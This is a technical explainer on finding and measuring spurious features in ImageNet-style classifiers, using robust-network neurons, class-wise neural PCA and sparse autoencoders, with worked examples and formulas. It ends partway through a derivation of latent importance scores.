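# Attributing image classifier decisions to object or spurious features by visualizing neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

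## What it means for a classifier to rely on a spurious feature

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the link between pictures and labels from many labelled examples. Research in this field often uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "hummingbird", "freight car" and "tench" (a fish), with about 1,300 training images per class. The network receives only the picture and its label, with no indication of which part of the picture the label refers to. It can therefore learn to recognize a class partly by things that tend to appear beside the object. A spurious feature is, roughly, a pattern of this kind that the network has learned to use as evidence for the class.

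Hummingbirds are the standard example because people often photograph them at feeders. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. They also collected photographs that show a feeder but no bird and that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird".

### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

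Developers usually split one collection of images at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, so the test images contain the same regularities as the training images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three give the same answers on new images with the same layout, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule the network uses. The network scored well on such images but dropped to guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, which showed that it had learned position.

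An ordinary hummingbird test set also fails to reveal this reliance. It contains birds at feeders and hardly any empty feeders, so a network loses no accuracy by treating the feeder as evidence of a hummingbird, and may even gain some. When Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the contributions of the spurious features they had identified in one ImageNet classifier, its test accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors came from classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where cropping had often removed the object from the test image and the classifier could only have got the right answer from the surroundings.

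A classifier can also be equally accurate on two classes but rely much more on spurious features for one of them. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) reports a network with 100% accuracy on both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". When heavy noise was added to the regions outside the object, the network still recognized about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

### How a classifier turns features into a score

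A network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The penultimate layer produces the last list before the class scores. For a picture $x$ this list is the activation vector $\phi(x)$, with $D$ entries; in ResNet-50, a widely used network, $D$ is 2,048. Each entry $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of one neuron. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for every class $k$, and computes

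$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k .$$

The result $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Since the formula is a sum, neuron $j$ contributes $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$ to the logit, which raises it when positive and lowers it when negative.

A feature here is any quantity computed inside the network that rises when some visual pattern is present. A single neuron can be a feature, but not always a good one, because it may respond to several unrelated patterns, in which case it is called polysemantic. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that 1,000 classes share 2,048 neurons, and that annotators had marked some neurons as part of the object for one class and as spurious for another, where the images for the two classes looked quite different. Instead of single neurons,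 they use principal components, which are weighted combinations of neurons along which the images of one class vary most.

Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds a layer's activations using a few active units, called latents, from a large set. It is meant to separate patterns that single neurons mix, so that a person can inspect one latent at a time without listing concepts beforehand. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) stresses this advantage.

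### Two definitions of "spurious"

Singla and Feizi define core attributes as the visual features that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious attributes as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it, like the fingers in pictures of a band aid. In their first study, they instead told crowd workers that an attribute was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. The workers marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognizably a dog. Asking whether the attribute is part of the object removed that confusion.

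They add a formal version. With $L$ for the label, $C$ for the core attributes and $S$ for the spurious ones, $L$ and $S$ are independent once $C$ is known:

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C).$$

For someone who has seen the whole bird, the feeder adds no information about the label. Singla and Feizi call even this account incomplete, because real images may have common causes that the three variables leave out.

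Neuhaus and colleagues bring the classifier into the definition. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some feature $s$, such as a feeder. They distinguish three grades:

- The feature is *correlated* with the class if it occurs frequently with the object but also without it, so that both $C_k \cap S$ and $S \setminus C_k$ contain images.
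- A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class.
- A spurious feature is *harmful* when it is enough to trigger the class with no object of that class in the image.

An invented example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose one neuron responds to hummingbird plumage and adds 3 to the "hummingbird" logit whenever the bird is visible, another responds to feeders and adds 4, and the highest-scoring other class always gets 2.5. A bird at a feeder gets 7 and a bird alone gets 3, so the classifier labels every hummingbird correctly. An empty feeder gets 4 and is also labeled a hummingbird, so the feeder feature is harmful. If the weight on the feeder neuron is halved, an empty feeder gets only 2 and is no longer labeled a hummingbird. The feeder still adds 2 to the hummingbird logit in every photograph where it appears, so the feature is spurious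 but not harmful. If the weight is zero, Neuhaus and colleagues would call the feature merely correlated. For Singla and Feizi, the feeder is a spurious attribute at all three weights because it is never part of a bird, and how much a given model relies on it has to be measured separately.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. A core feature responds to something that is always part of the object. A spurious feature responds to something that only tends to appear with the object, but the classifier still uses it to predict the class. Spurious features are harmful when they are enough on their own to produce that prediction.

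Neuhaus and colleagues describe two ways that relying on a spurious feature causes harm. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts class $k$ on images that contain the feature but not the object. For example, it labels empty feeders "hummingbird" and graffiti "freight car". These errors may not lower test accuracy. In the case of a *spurious shared feature*, two classes share the feature but it is more frequent in one of them, and the classifier assigns some images of the other class to that one. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the classifier labels many fountains with a jet "fireboat". These errors lower the test accuracy for fountains, but the cause cannot be identified from the accuracy alone. The same feature can cause both kinds of error. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a hummingbird feeder that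 the networks label "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class and the bee is clearly visible.

Both definitions assume that someone knows what the label is meant to pick out. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines spurious correlations relative to the task. The task determines which input features are relevant, any correlation between another input feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut exists once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used the statistical meaning, a correlation without causation. The others called a correlation spurious because it would not generalize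 to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was socially or ethically harmful (80), or was not what a human would use (53), with some papers giving several reasons.

Bell and Wang criticize Singla and Feizi in particular for leaving "relevant" undefined. One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", in which a person holds up a fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of labels includes "tench" but not "angler" or "person". The criticism is fair, but it matters less for a label that plainly names an object, such as "hummingbird", than for an ImageNet class like "lakeside", which names scenery.

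Papers also differ in their terminology. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders as names for the same phenomenon. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses "spurious" for concepts that a model relies on although they rarely occur with the class across several datasets. This sounds like the reverse of Singla and Feizi's wording, mostly because the reference sets differ. For example, Chen and colleagues find "bird feeder" to be a spurious concept for "hummingbird", and feeders can be common in ImageNet's hummingbird pictures but rare in a broader sample.

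### Features and heatmaps

A heatmap, the more familiar way to explain a prediction, colours an image by how much each region mattered for the score of one class. It shows where the evidence was but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap for the correct prediction centres on the head, with its black eye and red stripe. A viewer cannot tell from it whether colour or shape was decisive, or how much the plumage added. When Achtibat and colleagues divided the same prediction among the network's internal features, the largest contribution came from a dotted texture, which they located mainly on the bird's torso.

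A feature also recurs across images, so it can support a claim about a whole class, such as "hummingbird", while a heatmap supports only a claim about one image. One can collect the images in a dataset that activate the feature most strongly, see what they have in common, and then check which classes use the feature.

Even when working with features, it can be unclear what the network responds to. Singla and Feizi show a neuron whose activation map covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Only another picture, altered to increase the neuron's activation, made clear that the neuron responds to the wires. Achtibat and colleagues observe that a catalogue of such pictures shows which features a network can detect, but not which of them it used for a particular prediction.

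### The four claims behind an attribution

To say that a classifier relies on feeders to recognize hummingbirds is to make four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Step of the procedure that supports it |
|---|---|
| The feature responds to attribute A | Making the feature visible, then checking that the picture is a true account of it |
| The feature raises the score of class k | Measuring its contribution to the logit |
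| A is not part of the object | Human judgement of the feature's pictures against a description of the class |
| Disturbing A or the feature changes the prediction | Adding noise to the region, testing on real images with A and without the object, or suppressing the feature inside the network |

A latent may seem to respond to one thing but depend on something else. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information between all of them. Because of this mixing, the patch where a latent is most active may not be what makes it activate. One latent that looked like an open-mouth detector also required eyes and a nose.

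A feature may also respond reliably to A but contribute almost nothing to the prediction. Chen and colleagues found concepts that are often active in images of a class but contribute little to predicting it, probably because they also appear in other classes. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) criticize work on sparse autoencoders for concentrating on what latents encode and neglecting how they drive predictions.

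A feature can contribute a lot to a prediction without the prediction depending on it. In the invented example, the feeder supplies 4 of the 7 points for a bird at a feeder, but the bird's remaining 3 points still beat the competing class's 2.5. A test that only removes feeders from hummingbird photographs would find no change in the prediction and miss the harm, which appears when a photograph has a feeder but no bird. This is why Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, insist on controlled experiments to validate any interpretation of a feature. Sharma, who worked on aircraft images, both blurred image regions and suppressed latents because the two interventions test different things. Blurring a region shows whether the prediction depends on it through any internal route, while suppressing a latent shows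 whether the prediction depends on that latent, regardless of what in the image activated it.

A medical case from Dreyer and colleagues has all four parts. They trained a classifier to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using the output of a network trained on medical images and text. One of the latents that contributed most to "non-melanoma" responded to a red hue, which they judged to be a background artefact rather than part of the lesion. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if red pushes the classifier towards "non-melanoma".

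It is hard to judge whether the red hue belongs to the object, because some melanomas are red or pink. After Dreyer and colleagues retrained the classifier to depend less on the hue, the same latent counted slightly towards melanoma. They accept this as valid only if the red that the latent responds to lies in the lesion.

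## Choosing which internal features to examine

An audit can only detect spurious features among those selected for inspection. In the melanoma study, researchers found the red hue because a sparse autoencoder happened to have a latent for it. Researchers mainly choose from a network's existing neurons, principal components computed separately for each class, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Each of these is a direction in a layer's activation space, so the later steps of an audit are much the same for all three. The preparation differs, as does the kind of spurious feature the audit misses.

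### Neurons of a robust model

Neurons come free with the network, but those of an ordinary classifier are hard to read. When someone alters an image step by step to raise one neuron's activation, the result is often noise, or a picture that looks unchanged. Singla and Feizi therefore examine the neurons of an adversarially robust ResNet-50. Its training minimizes a worst-case error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 3} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) \Big].$$

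For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$ of length 3 or less that most increases the classification error $\mathcal{L}$. The length is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies even the altered image correctly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 3 changes each value by about two brightness levels out of 255, which a viewer would hardly notice.

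A network that withstands such changes cannot depend much on faint patterns that the changes would erase. Raising the activation of one of its neurons requires visible changes to the image, which tend to show a person what the neuron responds to. Heatmaps of the neuron's activation are also easier to interpret. However, the network is less accurate. In a comparison by Neuhaus and colleagues, Singla and Feizi's robust network classified 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

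With 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer and 1,000 classes, there are about two million neuron-class pairs to judge. For each class, Singla and Feizi inspect only the five neurons that contribute most to its logit on average. This makes human inspection feasible but leaves out any spurious feature ranked lower for that class. They also warn that their approach may fail for cues without a location in the image, such as gender or race, because neither a heatmap nor an altered picture can show them.

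Robust training doesn't eliminate polysemanticity. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network encodes more patterns than its layer has dimensions, so several patterns have to share a neuron. Singla and Feizi reduce the problem by judging each neuron separately for each class, using only images that the robust network assigns to that class. A neuron that responds to both wires and twigs might respond only to wires in the cougar images. This doesn't help when one pattern is spread over several neurons and none of them contributes enough to enter the top five.

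### Principal components of one class

Neuhaus and colleagues deal with that case by combining neurons that rise and fall together within one class. They call the method class-wise neural PCA, short for principal component analysis, and start from the logit formula. For class $k$, they multiply each neuron's activation by the weight that the final layer gives it:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x).$$

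The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, so $\psi_k(x)$ lists what each neuron contributes to the logit for image $x$. Adding up its entries and the constant $b_k$ gives the logit $f_k(x)$. Next they average these lists over the class's training images, whose index set is $I_k$, to get the class mean $\bar\psi_k$, and compute the covariance matrix

$$C = \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)^{\top}.$$

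The eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_D$ of this matrix are the principal components. They have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, and the ones with the largest eigenvalues point in the directions along which the class's images differ most. Because they span the whole space, any image's deviation from the class mean is a sum of steps along them:

$$\psi_k(x) = \bar\psi_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} c_l(x)\, v_l , \qquad c_l(x) = v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big).$$

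Summing the entries on both sides turns this into a statement about the logit. If the entries of $v_l$ add up to $\sigma_l$, component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \sigma_l\, c_l(x) ,$$

and the logit becomes

$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) .$$

The constant term $\bar f_k$ is the average logit of the class's training images, so the logits of two images differ only through their $\alpha$ values. The factor $c_l(x)$ measures how far the image lies along the component, and $\sigma_l$ measures how much a step in that direction changes the logit. A component whose entries add up to zero therefore contributes nothing to the logit, even if its variance is large.

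Ranking neurons by the variance of their contributions can reveal features that ranking by average misses, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plumage neuron and a beak neuron each add about 4 to the "hummingbird" logit in every training image, varying independently with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A feeder neuron adds 3, but only in the 15% of images with a feeder. Its average contribution is 0.45, so it ranks last by average. Its variance is $3^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85$, or about 1.15, against 0.25 for each of the others, so it ranks first by variance. If four neurons shared the feeder signal equally, each would have a variance of only about 0.07. But because they would vary together, the direction that combines them would have a variance of about 0.29 and still rank first.

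Something similar happened with real hummingbird images. In the robust network that Neuhaus and colleagues used for their own search, the second component picked out images with a clearly visible feeder, and the third picked out images with part of one. For a fair comparison of methods, they also computed the top five components in Singla and Feizi's network and examined them alongside that network's top five neurons. The five neurons' most activating images all looked much alike, and none of the neurons revealed the feeder. The components separated the class into visibly different groups, because each component is at right angles to the earlier ones and so cannot simply repeat them. Later tests on photographs of feeders without birds showed that Singla and Feizi's network does rely on the feeder too.

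Neuhaus and colleagues report similar differences for "koala" (eucalyptus leaves), "indigo bunting" (twigs) and "mountain bike" (forest). They chose these examples themselves, and they were looking only for harmful spurious features, whereas Singla and Feizi were looking for any spurious feature. The hummingbird result is still useful evidence because both methods used the same network and the same number of candidates.

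People cannot inspect 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes. The eigenvalues and the $\alpha$ values shrink quickly, so Neuhaus and colleagues keep only the 128 components with the largest variance. For each one, they start from a plain gray image and alter it to increase $\alpha$. A person then examines the ten components whose images the classifier assigns to the class with the highest confidence. This selection favours harmful features, since a confident "hummingbird" prediction for an image that shows no bird is already strong evidence of a spurious feature. It can miss a spurious feature that only changes the outcome of close decisions. One person needed about 45 seconds to judge the ten components of a class.

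Subtracting the class mean can hide features that appear in nearly every image of the class. If almost every training photograph of some fish showed a hand holding it, the hand's contribution would hardly vary, so it would become part of the constant term and no leading component would show it. A ranking of neurons by average contribution might. A component can also mix several patterns, just as a neuron can, because components are at right angles to each other and the patterns in photographs need not be.

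### Sparse autoencoders

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders as solutions to the same problem under different constraints. Both approximate a table $A$ of activation vectors as closely as possible by $ZD^{\top}$, where $D$ is a dictionary of directions and $Z$ is a table of coefficients. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder does not, and it can have far more directions than the layer has neurons, but only a few can be active at once.

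The standard version has two steps, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, write out. Let $h$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. An encoder turns it into $n$ latent activations, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

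ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $z_i$ is the amount of it in the reconstruction. Training leaves the classifier untouched and adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimize

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the $\ell_1$ penalty, adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of latent activation, so a latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty also makes activations too small for the latents that do belong in the reconstruction.

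The top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. The user chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. A third type, the gated autoencoder, computes separately which latents are active and how strongly they activate.

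#### Layer, position, width and sparsity

Anyone training an autoencoder has to choose which layer to train it on. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained top-k autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers: one trained on labelled images, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on images without labels). Early layers mostly had latents for colours, lines and corners, and late layers had latents for objects and their parts. Latents in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some responded to things like the narrow space between two objects. Late layers represent the kind of pattern that a feeder or a patch of graffiti forms, and latents in these layers also affect the class score through fewer intermediate steps.

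A vision transformer holds one activation vector for each image patch and usually one more, the class token, that gathers information about the whole image. Latents trained on patches come with a location, which an auditor needs to mask a region later. Patches also supply far more training data. Fel and colleagues got over 250 million vectors from one pass through ImageNet with DINOv2, while class tokens would have supplied about 1.3 million. Olson and colleagues used class tokens, which are the better match if the classifier's final layer takes only that token as input, but they then had to compute a separate relevance map to find where in the image a latent's evidence came from.

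Researchers have not agreed on a value for the width $n$ or the sparsity. Fel and colleagues used five times as many latents as the layer has neurons, and Olson and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 times as many. Sharma used 8,192 latents for 768 neurons in the aircraft study. Kim and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

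Widening a sparse autoencoder does not necessarily produce finer features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) widened autoencoders on CLIP from four to sixteen times the number of neurons, and the top-k version's latent for golden retrievers stayed almost the same. A standard autoencoder with the $\ell_1$ penalty had one broad latent for beer-related objects, while their new method found separate latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. In an audit of the class "beer bottle", labeling the broad latent either core or spurious would be partly wrong, because a bottle neck is part of the object and beer in a glass is not.

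Wide autoencoders also contain dead latents, which never activate, and latents that duplicate each other's direction. Duplicates can mislead an auditor who suppresses one latent and sees no effect, because the duplicate may still carry the signal.

Sparsity involves a trade-off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) measured it on CT and MRI scans, using 32 combinations of width and sparsity. For DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, the setting they judged best overall ranked first for latents with a single meaning but only eleventh for how well a few latents could replace the full activations in recognizing anatomy.

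#### How interpretable the latents are

People find latents easier to understand than neurons. Kim and colleagues drew 640 visualizations per layer at random from latents and neurons and rated each as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it showed a latent or a neuron. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated latents clearly higher in every layer. However, the neurons came from ordinary vision transformers, which tend to be more polysemantic than older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. The result does not show that latents are easier to understand than the neurons of a robust model, and an auditor of an ImageNet classifier has to choose between those two.

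Wesp and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe latents from their most activating scans, then used a separate run of the same model to pick the right description out of five. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents, compared with 20 expected by chance. These latents had scored highest for having a single meaning, so accuracy would probably be lower for the average latent.

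Olson and colleagues used the hierarchy of categories behind ImageNet's labels to look for latents that are active on all the classes in one higher category, such as whales or warships, and on nothing else. Across 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 latents came within 1% of this standard, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of the original neurons. Most latents did not match any category in the hierarchy, although many may respond to colours, parts or backgrounds, which the hierarchy does not list.

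Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder's latents are meaningful. Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on a medical network and on a version of it with random weights. The autoencoders explained 89% to 94% of the variance in the trained network's activations and 59% to 92% in the random network's. These ranges overlap, even though the random network's latents were nearly useless for recognizing anatomy.

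A decent reconstruction does not guarantee that the autoencoder has kept what the classifier needs. Chatzoudis and colleagues gave CLIP reconstructed activations in place of the originals. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of ImageNet pictures, one CLIP model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%, depending on the autoencoder. Losses on other datasets were much smaller, and in one case accuracy rose. Olson and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the latents and lost little or no accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy was 83.8% with the latents and 83.2% with the original activations for DINOv2, and 78.3% and 80.1% for a ResNet. The latents can therefore hold most of the information even when the original classifier performs poorly on the reconstructed activations. An auditor should check accuracy on reconstructed activations before trusting the latents, because the audit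 will miss any spurious feature in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

The neurons of a given classifier are fixed, and its principal components follow from them by calculation. Autoencoder latents also depend on the random numbers that start the training. To measure how much, Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder several times and compared the dictionaries. They paired each latent direction $d_i$ in one run with a partner $d'_{\pi(i)}$ in another, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that makes the average similarity as high as possible:

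$$\mathrm{Stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\!\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On DINOv2, top-k autoencoders scored 0.54 and autoencoders with the $\ell_1$ penalty scored 0.71. Older dictionary methods based on matrix factorization scored about 0.93 but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. In one pair of runs, the second most important latent for "rabbit" had no real counterpart in the other run.

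Choi and colleagues repeated the measurement in October 2026 over nine combinations of width and sparsity. Top-k autoencoders averaged 0.73 on DINOv2 and 0.67 on CLIP. Matryoshka autoencoders, another popular design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, averaged only 0.50 and 0.37. For some unstable top-k latents, the partners in other runs responded to unrelated images. Autoencoders trained on language models have the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. They conclude that latents are a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

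Several groups have proposed remedies, and not all of them have held up:

- Fel and colleagues force each latent direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or close to one, which raised stability on DINOv2 to about 0.93. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces the gain to something else: all the runs started from the same cluster centres. An ordinary top-k autoencoder with that starting point had an instability score of 0.07 on vision activations, against 0.24 for the constrained version and 0.43 for a top-k autoencoder with a random start.
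- Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue on theoretical grounds that ordinary autoencoders are bound to be unstable, and they modify the top-k design. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, averaged over two vision and two language models, the modified version had slightly more stable directions than plain top-k (0.77 against 0.73). The latent activations agreed much less from run to run (0.43 against 0.69).
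- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction and reports better stability on a language model, Gemma 2 2B.
- Choi and colleagues replace the encoder with an optimization that searches for the best few latents for each input separately. Stability rose to 0.84 on DINOv2 and 0.78 on CLIP, at a higher training cost.

Choi and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known directions and found that methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to recover those directions, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a method has found the true directions when its runs start independently. But if the runs all start from the same cluster centres, they may agree simply because none of them moved far.

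Instability harms an audit less than one would expect from the averages, because the latents that matter most also tend to recur across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while unstable ones had little effect individually. Groups of unstable latents often covered the same small region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. A spurious pattern in such a region would be real, but no single latent would reliably represent it.

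An auditor with time for only one run can still estimate which latents to trust. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that six statistics from a single run, including how crowded a latent's surroundings are, ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent activates. About 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active at a time, but almost none were when 256 were active, so a less sparse setting can leave few stable latents to choose from.

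### The audited model's own features or a borrowed detector

Singla and Feizi, and Neuhaus and colleagues, take their features from a robust network but want to learn about ordinary classifiers, which are more accurate and more widely used. They use the robust network to find patterns such as feeders in the training images, and then test whether another classifier depends on them. This works to the extent that spurious features come from the training images, which all the classifiers share. The robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled empty feeders "hummingbird", and the same four agreed on wrong labels for images of every other feature that Neuhaus and colleagues illustrate. The researchers searched for such images, so this shows that reliance can carry over, but not how often it does. The robust network can also propose features that the audited classifier ignores, and it will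 miss any that only the audited classifier has learned.

Neuhaus and colleagues offer a way to carry a component across. Let $\tilde\psi_k$ be the contribution vector of the audited classifier for class $k$, and $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ the activity of the component found in the robust network. The matching direction is

$$b_l^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)}{\Big\| \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s) \Big\|_2} .$$

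This formula sums the audited classifier's deviations from its class mean, giving more weight to images where the robust network's feeder component is stronger. The result is the direction in the audited classifier that varies most closely with that component. The formula returns a direction even if the audited classifier doesn't represent feeders, so the match needs testing.

Features can also be examined directly inside the audited model. Kim and colleagues traced how latents in an ordinary vision transformer contribute to the class score for a single image. They examined seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features and found the spurious feature each time. For "freight car", a latent for graffiti fed into the final freight-car latent alongside others for containers and wheels. But they already knew which classes to examine, which made the task easier than finding an unknown problem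 among a thousand classes.

The neural PCA calculation works for any classifier with a linear final layer, robust or not. Neuhaus and colleagues think the most activating training images are enough in principle to recognize a spurious component. Without a robust network, though, an auditor loses the synthesized picture, which gives an early sign of whether the feature is harmful.

### Matching the features to the audit

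Neural PCA on a robust network is the best starting point for examining every class of an ImageNet classifier. It yields ten candidate features per class, gives the same result every time, and is good at exposing features that appear in only part of a class. For any class whose photographs all look alike, it makes sense to add the five neurons with the largest average contribution, because in those classes a spurious feature can be part of the class mean, which PCA subtracts.

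A classifier trained on specialized images, such as scans or aircraft, usually has no robust counterpart whose features could be examined instead. In that case, a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own activations is worth the effort, as it is when the question concerns one particular model rather than a family trained on the same data. Patch activations from a late layer are suitable if the audit will later mask image regions, and class-token activations if it will only suppress latents. It is advisable to train the autoencoder at least three times from independent random starts and to use as main evidence the latents that have a close match in the other runs. Choi and colleagues set the threshold for a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

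An auditor with only an afternoon to check one or two suspect classes can run neural PCA on the classifier, which needs no extra training, and inspect the training images that most activate each component. This can reveal a spurious feature such as a bird feeder, but finding none doesn't show that the classifier is free of them. Sparse autoencoders have the same limitation, since one training run may produce no latent for a pattern that the next run may well capture.

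## Measuring how much a feature contributes to a class

There are too many neurons, principal components and latents for a person to inspect them all for every class, so an auditor ranks these features by how much they add to the class's score and looks only at the top of the list.

### The importance score for neurons

The logit is a sum of contributions, one per neuron, so the simplest ranking uses each neuron's average contribution. Let $J_k$ be the training images that the network classifies as class $k$. Singla and Feizi define the Neural Feature Importance of neuron $j$ for class $k$ as

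$$\mathrm{IV}_{k,j} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j^{(k)}, \qquad \bar\phi_j^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|J_k|}\sum_{x \in J_k} \phi_j(x).$$

A neuron gets a high score only if it is active in the images of the class and the final layer gives it a large positive weight. The scores of all the neurons, plus the constant $b_k$, add up to the average logit of those images. $J_k$ includes images that the network assigns to the class by mistake, but Neuhaus and colleagues report that the top five neurons stay the same if one uses the images whose true label is $k$ instead.

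Here is an invented example with three neurons, two classes and no constants:

| Neuron responds to | Mean activation in "hummingbird" images | Weight for "hummingbird" | Importance for "hummingbird" | Mean activation in "bee" images | Weight for "bee" | Importance for "bee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumage | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Flowers | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
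| Foliage | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The foliage neuron is the most active of the three in both classes, but its weights are so small that it adds little to either logit. An auditor who can examine only two neurons per class would choose plumage and flowers for "hummingbird", and flowers and foliage for "bee".

### The same score for autoencoder latents

A latent has no weight of its own in the final layer, but its decoder direction has one. Suppose the autoencoder works on the penultimate layer. Dreyer and colleagues write the activation vector as the reconstruction plus an explicit error $\varepsilon(x)$:

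$$\phi(x) = \sum_{l} z_l(x)\, d_l + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \varepsilon(x).$$

Putting this into the logit formula gives

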